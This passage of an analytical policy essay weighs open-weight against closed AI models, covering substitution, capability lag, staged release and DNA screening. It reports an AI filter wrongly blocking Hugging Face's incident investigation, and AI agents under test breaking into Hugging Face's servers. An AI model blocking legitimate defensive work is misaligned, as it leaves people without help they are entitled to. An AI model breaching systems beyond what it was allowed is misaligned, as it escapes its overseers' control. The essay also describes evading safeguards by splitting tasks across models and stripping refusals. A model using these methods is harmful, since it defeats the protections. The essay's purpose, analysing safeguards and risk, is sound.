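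AI Forensics then published its own app, which recorded requests but never made an image. It received 1,081 submissions within a week, and 73% of them were sexual, although nothing about the app suggested that use. About one in 15 of the sexual requests, or roughly 50, targeted a minor. By running the app, AI Forensics could see the kind of requests that the developer of a downloaded model never can. The operators of the other apps could presumably have seen such requests too, and blocked them.

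Some companies sell access to open models altered to remove refusals. SC Media reports on one that offers them through a website and an API. It lets customers add their own restrictions, but had not yet introduced robust identity checks at the time of the report. Too little has been published to say how common such services are.

### Whether removing models helps

The Civitai case supports the objection that removing models only moves them elsewhere. A host can block exact copies of a deleted file by comparing digital fingerprints, but a small change to the file gives it a new fingerprint. Removal can also draw attention to a model, as when Civitai's announcement led users to start an archive.

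People who defend removal reply that most users are not so determined. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told Stokel-Walker that criminals could strip out safeguards themselves, but that there is a gap between doing so and offering the results to everyone. Suppose 1,000 people would try a deepfake model if it appeared in an ordinary search, but only 100 of them would look for it on an obscure archive. Removing the model from the large sites would prevent 900 people from using it, even if every file survived. Most of that benefit disappears if another large site lists the model in its search results, as Hugging Face did with some of Civitai's models.

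X's paywall for Grok gives this reply some support, since far fewer images appeared after X added that modest obstacle. But Grok users had to pay, while a copied model is free once they find it. A direct test would compare the number of deepfakes in circulation before and after a host removed the models, while allowing for other changes during the same months.

The case for removal also depends on what the model is for. A tool that makes nude pictures of a named politician has hardly any legitimate use, so a host loses little by deleting it, even if this affects only casual users. Models without refusals are harder to judge. Stokel-Walker cites Anthropic tests in which one open-weight model wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts. In a separate set of Anthropic's tests, the same model complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed. Security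 teams want such models to test their own defences, and if hosts deleted them all, those teams would have to make their own copies, as attackers would.

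## How do open weights change what safeguards on closed services achieve?

A filter on a closed service can stop someone from getting a harmful answer there, but the same person can ask an open-weight model instead. Economists call it substitution when people switch to a similar product because the first has become more expensive or harder to get. A closed service's safeguards therefore prevent harm only to the extent that the open-weight model is less capable, is more expensive or takes more skill to use.

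### What a blocked user does next

Suppose 1,000 people each attempt a harmful project that nobody can complete without AI. With an unguarded closed model, 40% of them, or 400, would succeed. The provider's safeguards shut out 95% of the 1,000, so 50 get through and 20 succeed. Without open models, the safeguards would prevent 380 of the 400 successes.

But some of the 950 blocked people may switch to an open model. The table shows how many successes the safeguards still prevent, depending on how well the open model works and how many people switch. (All the numbers in this example are invented.)

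| Success rate with the open model | Everyone switches | Half switch | One in ten switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 380 | 380 | 380 |
| 4% | 342 | 361 | 376 |
| 20% | 190 | 285 | 361 |
| 40%, as good as the closed model | 0 | 190 | 342 |

When an open model is as good as a closed one, the effect of the closed model's safeguards depends on how many would-be misusers switch. If all of them do, the safeguards achieve nothing, but if only one in ten has the patience or the hardware to switch, the safeguards still prevent most of the harm.

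Substitution also reduces the benefit of improving the filter. Without an open model, blocking 99% of these people instead of 95% would reduce successes from 20 to 4. If everyone who is blocked switches to an open model with a 20% success rate, the same improvement would reduce successes from 210 to 202, and 198 of those would come from the open model.

How much a closed service's safeguards achieve depends on the task. Open and closed models can both write a convincing phishing email, so a filter against phishing mostly just inconveniences the sender. The filter matters most for tasks that the best closed models can do and open ones can't yet. If open models are four months behind, a capability that appears in a closed model in January will appear in an open one around May. The closed service's safeguards can then delay misuse of that capability by about four months, and for longer among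 people who never switch to an open model.

### How far behind are open models?

In May 2026, Epoch AI, a research organisation that combines many benchmarks into one index of capability, estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. For each day, it found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day. This rule favours open models, because one can count as having caught up while its estimated score is still lower. When Epoch AI required a higher score, the estimated gap was six months.

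The average difference was 8 index points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released more than eight months apart. Epoch AI warns that its estimate may be too small because open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, and closed developers don't always release their strongest models. Unreleased models matter less for substitution, since a blocked user couldn't have used them anyway.

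*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) in July 2026, covers only cyber skills. The strongest open model was GLM-5.2, released that June. On 70 short tasks it did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was four months older. On longer simulated attacks it only matched Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older. AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

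AISI used only a few simulated networks, none with active defenders, so it treats that comparison as weaker evidence. It also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models. Its results do not cover biology.

Open models were cheaper too. At the developers' advertised prices, one long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with either Claude model, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, although V4-Pro didn't get as far. However, those prices are for the developers' hosted services, where the operator could monitor users. Running an open model privately may cost more.

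The size of the gap depends on the skill. In July 2026, AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 for *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). One test measured how far a model got in exploiting 41 known flaws in part of the Chrome browser. Leading US models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, according to TechInformed. Kimi K3 never reached the final stage, in which the attacker can run any code. The most capable comparison models reached it for an average of 20 flaws.

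TechInformed notes that the institutes switched off the US models' filters for this comparison, although the public versions have them on. This makes sense for measuring capability, but a blocked user has to choose between the open model and the closed one with its filters on. Kimi K3 helped with offensive work without refusing, so it may have been more useful to an attacker despite its lower score.

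Later estimates are similar. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts open models about 4.4 months behind closed ones, using data from METR, an organisation that measures how long a task (in human working time) AI models can complete. At that lag, the best open model can handle tasks of about seven hours when the best closed one can handle 12-hour tasks. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted a lag of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December, but 177 days for Amazon's Ergo.

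None of these estimates measures how much a model helps someone commit a crime, or how many blocked users would switch to an open model. A four-month gap in general ability could be much longer for a particular dangerous skill, especially if the open model's developer filtered the relevant material out of the training data.

### Using both kinds of model

Safeguards on a closed service may also protect less than its capability lead over open models suggests, because users can combine models. Suppose a project has ten parts, and an open model can do eight of them, including all those the closed service would refuse. The other two are too hard for the open model but look harmless, so the closed model does them. The user finishes a project that neither model could have completed alone, and the closed provider sees only two ordinary requests.

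The experiment in which a small unguarded model divided up questions for GPT-5 is evidence that this can work, at least for multiple-choice questions. The operator of the chikungunya platform combined models in a simpler way, by automatically sending another model the requests that Claude refused.

Developers can also use closed models to improve open ones. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, writes in a post on Anthropic's website that large-scale distillation can bring Chinese models to within a few months of American ones. If he is right, closing fraudulent accounts prevents misuse of Claude through those accounts and also helps preserve the capability gap that makes Claude's other safeguards worth having. Amodei doesn't estimate how large the gap would be without distillation.

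### Misuse that moves out of sight

A provider that monitors its users more strictly may drive some of them to systems that nobody monitors. In another invented example, 1,000 people try to misuse a closed service. The provider catches half of them before they finish, which ends their projects, and 200 of the other 500 (40%) succeed. The provider then introduces a passport check, and 600 of the 1,000 leave for an open model, where 120 (20%) succeed. The provider catches 80% of the 400 who stay, and 32 of the remaining 80 succeed.

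The passport check lowers the total from 200 to 152, but the provider now catches 320 people instead of 500 and learns nothing about the 600 who left. If the open model were as good as the closed one, 240 of those 600 would succeed and the total would rise to 272. With the check in place, the total exceeds the original 200 once the open model's success rate is above 28%.

It is very hard to find out how many users would leave, because a provider can see that someone has closed an account but not what they do next. The bird flu researcher's case illustrates the loss of information, since there would have been no provider to notice if the researcher had used an open model from the start.

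Strict filters also drive away legitimate users, including people responding to an attack. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's servers. To investigate, Hugging Face wanted to take the attackers' software apart and see how it worked. Safeguards on advanced closed models, including Claude Opus and Fable, wrongly flagged this work as an attempt to exploit a system and blocked it. According to CBS News, Hugging Face then used open-weight models to help with the investigation.

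This is good evidence that a filter can obstruct a defender in an emergency. It is less clear how much the open models helped, or whether a closed model with fewer restrictions would have done better. Programmes that give verified defenders access to such a closed model could solve the problem, but only for organisations that join before they need it. With an open model, a victim can start work at once and keep its stolen passwords and server records on its own machines.

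### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the risk it adds beyond what existing models and other tools already make possible. If ten open models can already write phishing emails, an eleventh adds very little risk, because withholding it would hardly hinder a fraudster. Marginal risk is therefore a sensible way to judge a single release decision.

How much an open model adds to the risk of misuse depends on what the developer compares it with, and *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that a shared baseline is often difficult to establish. In one of OpenAI's tests of practical biology knowledge before the release of gpt-oss, the model scored only 1.2 percentage points below the company's closed frontier model. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well, so gpt-oss added little compared with them. But the best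 models in the test scored within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, so gpt-oss might have added a great deal compared with a textbook and a search engine.

Every release in a long series can pass this test while the total risk keeps rising. If developers publish a model only when it is at most 20% riskier than the riskiest open model already available, ten releases can raise the risk to about 6.2 times its starting level (1.2^10). At one such release every two months, that would take less than two years.

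One remedy is to also compare each model with a fixed baseline, such as the open models available in January 2026. A developer can fairly say that withholding one model achieves little when rivals have published similar ones, but if every developer reasons this way, the releases will continue. The fixed baseline is therefore more useful to a government or industry body, which can influence many releases at once, than to a single developer. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers periodically review whether the cumulative trend should change their threshold for release.

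They also suggest lighter checks for models well below the closed frontier. That keeps the burden off small developers, but because the frontier keeps advancing, a model a year behind it in 2028 could be much more dangerous than anything available in 2026.

### The dispute over open release

Kimi K3 set off a public argument about these questions in July 2026. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that the model alarmed Silicon Valley by nearly matching American models' performance at a fraction of the cost. The Trump administration was considering action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of distillation.

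On 24 July, technology companies published an open letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), urging policymakers not to restrict open models prematurely. PPC Land counted 77 signatories at first, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, and by 3 August there were more than 270. The signatories argue that open weights let a hospital or a start-up build on an advanced model without training its own or depending on one supplier, and that competition keeps prices down.

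The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace, but they argue that attackers will have advanced AI anyway, so defenders need comparable models. They also dispute that closed models are inherently safe, since an intruder can steal one and outsiders may be unable to detect its faults. They add that if society relies on a few closed models, each becomes a single point of failure. They want protections tied to demonstrated harms.

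Amodei replied three days later that Anthropic had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and he called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He thinks banning US businesses from using Chinese models would protect American AI companies from competition but do nothing about misuse, because legitimate US businesses are unlikely to be the ones misusing them. He wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, with exemptions for weaker ones. The tests would have to be global, and he believes China might cooperate on preventing biological weapons out of self-interest.

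His main disagreement with the letter is over its claim that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks it is at least as likely to help attackers more, and gives biology as an example. A capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, but developing and distributing a defence would take years even in the best case.

Both sides have commercial interests in the outcome. Nvidia sells chips to anyone who runs a model, and Anthropic sells access to closed models. OpenAI's position is less clear. It signed the letter, but two days before the letter was published, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were both warning policymakers about powerful open models.

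The evidence on whether defenders or attackers benefit more probably differs by field. The Hugging Face case supports the signatories on cybersecurity, where a defender can use a model the same day. Zhang is more doubtful, because a defender has to guard against every exploit while an attacker needs only one to succeed. He also cites early polling in which experts leaned towards a short-term advantage for attackers. Amodei's argument is stronger in biology, because vaccines can't be rolled out overnight.

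Özcan and colleagues propose tiered release, in which how openly a model is released depends on how risky it is and how well its developer can show that it is safe. They observe that one company can freely publish a model that another would consider too dangerous to release. In their view, the lack of a catastrophe so far does not prove safety, and waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake.

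The letter and the tiered proposal place the burden of proof on opposite sides. Harm from open models is hard to demonstrate because private use leaves so few traces, and safety may be even harder to demonstrate. Zhang quotes the machine-learning professor David Krueger, who told Canadian legislators that current tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. Amodei would let tests decide whether a model is released, but his post doesn't specify what result should stop a release.

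### Stricter limits and staged release

A developer that expects to be unable to observe its users can set a stricter limit on an open model's capabilities. Suppose it accepts at most a 1% chance that a user who attempts a certain harmful project will complete it. On a hosted service whose safeguards stop 95% of attempts, a model with a 20% success rate without safeguards would just meet that limit. If the developer publishes the weights, it has to assume that the safeguards will be removed, so the success rate without them must be no more than 1%.

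AISI's tests support that assumption. Safeguards barely hindered its work with open models, and DeepSeek V4-Pro occasionally refused a task but complied after a few repeated attempts. There is weaker evidence that developers can measure such limits precisely. Zhang reports that even after extensive testing, Anthropic couldn't rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 might help a moderately resourced state develop weapons of mass destruction.

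Tse and colleagues sort models into green, yellow and red zones in their November 2026 framework. Developers can publish the weights of a green model if the risk remains acceptable even after others modify it. For a yellow model, Tse and colleagues recommend a restricted or staged release, such as to vetted researchers or through a hosted service first. A red model stays unpublished until a new assessment clears it. If a published model later moves into the red zone, only protections elsewhere in society can still help.

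Z.AI, which co-wrote the framework, released its own GLM-5.3 in stages. Vetted security partners first tested the model in controlled settings, then more users got access through a hosted service, and Z.AI published the weights after completing its safety evaluations. This shows that a commercial developer can stage a release and still publish the weights. It is unknown whether the delay prevented any harm.

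How long each stage lasts also matters. Moonshot made Kimi K3 available on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. Those eleven days were enough for the British and American institutes to run some tests, but not for most companies to fix their software.

Staged release does not require observing users after the weights are published but, like a lower limit, it constrains only the developers who adopt it. If a rival has already published an equally capable model, the delay protects nobody.

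### Protections at the point of harm

Many harmful projects eventually need more than an AI model, such as a piece of DNA or an unprotected computer. A check at that point works the same way whether the attacker used a closed model, an open one or none. In the first example, if everyone switches to an open model with a 20% success rate, 210 people succeed. A later check that stopped 80% of them would leave 42, compared with 202 under the better filter.

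Companies that make DNA to order can compare each order with the sequences of dangerous organisms and ask who the customer is. They observe their own customers, so they don't need to know which AI model anyone used. The existing checks have had serious gaps. In *Evaluating the Robustness of Current Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024), Edison, Toner and Esvelt report ordering disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies, 36 of which shipped them.

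Better screening software can close some gaps. In *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening*, Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues (2025) used AI to design tens of thousands of altered versions of 72 dangerous proteins, and existing screening tools missed many of them. After updates, the tools caught about 97% of the versions judged most likely to work. The researchers worked only on computers and didn't make the proteins. Even a perfect tool helps only at companies that use it, and a criminal can look for a company that doesn't.

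For cyberattacks, the equivalent protection is to fix vulnerable software before attackers exploit it. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as time to prepare, when defenders can use the strongest closed models before similar capabilities become available without safeguards. Anthropic tries to use this time by giving selected organisations early access to its cyber models, through a programme that The Next Web identifies as Project Glasswing.

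A fix protects only the computers on which someone installs it. The WannaCry attack hit hundreds of thousands of computers in May 2017, about two months after Microsoft had published a fix for the flaw it exploited. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days from the release of a fix to patch half of the serious vulnerabilities that attackers were known to be exploiting. About 8% were still unpatched after a year.

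A gap of four to seven months therefore gives many organisations time to install a fix, if somebody finds the flaw and repairs the software early in that period. The slowest organisations, such as a hospital with old equipment that it can't easily update or switch off, need longer.

Other kinds of misuse have no comparable checkpoint. A website can block a fake nude image when someone uploads it, but a teenager who makes one on a home computer may send it straight to a private group chat.
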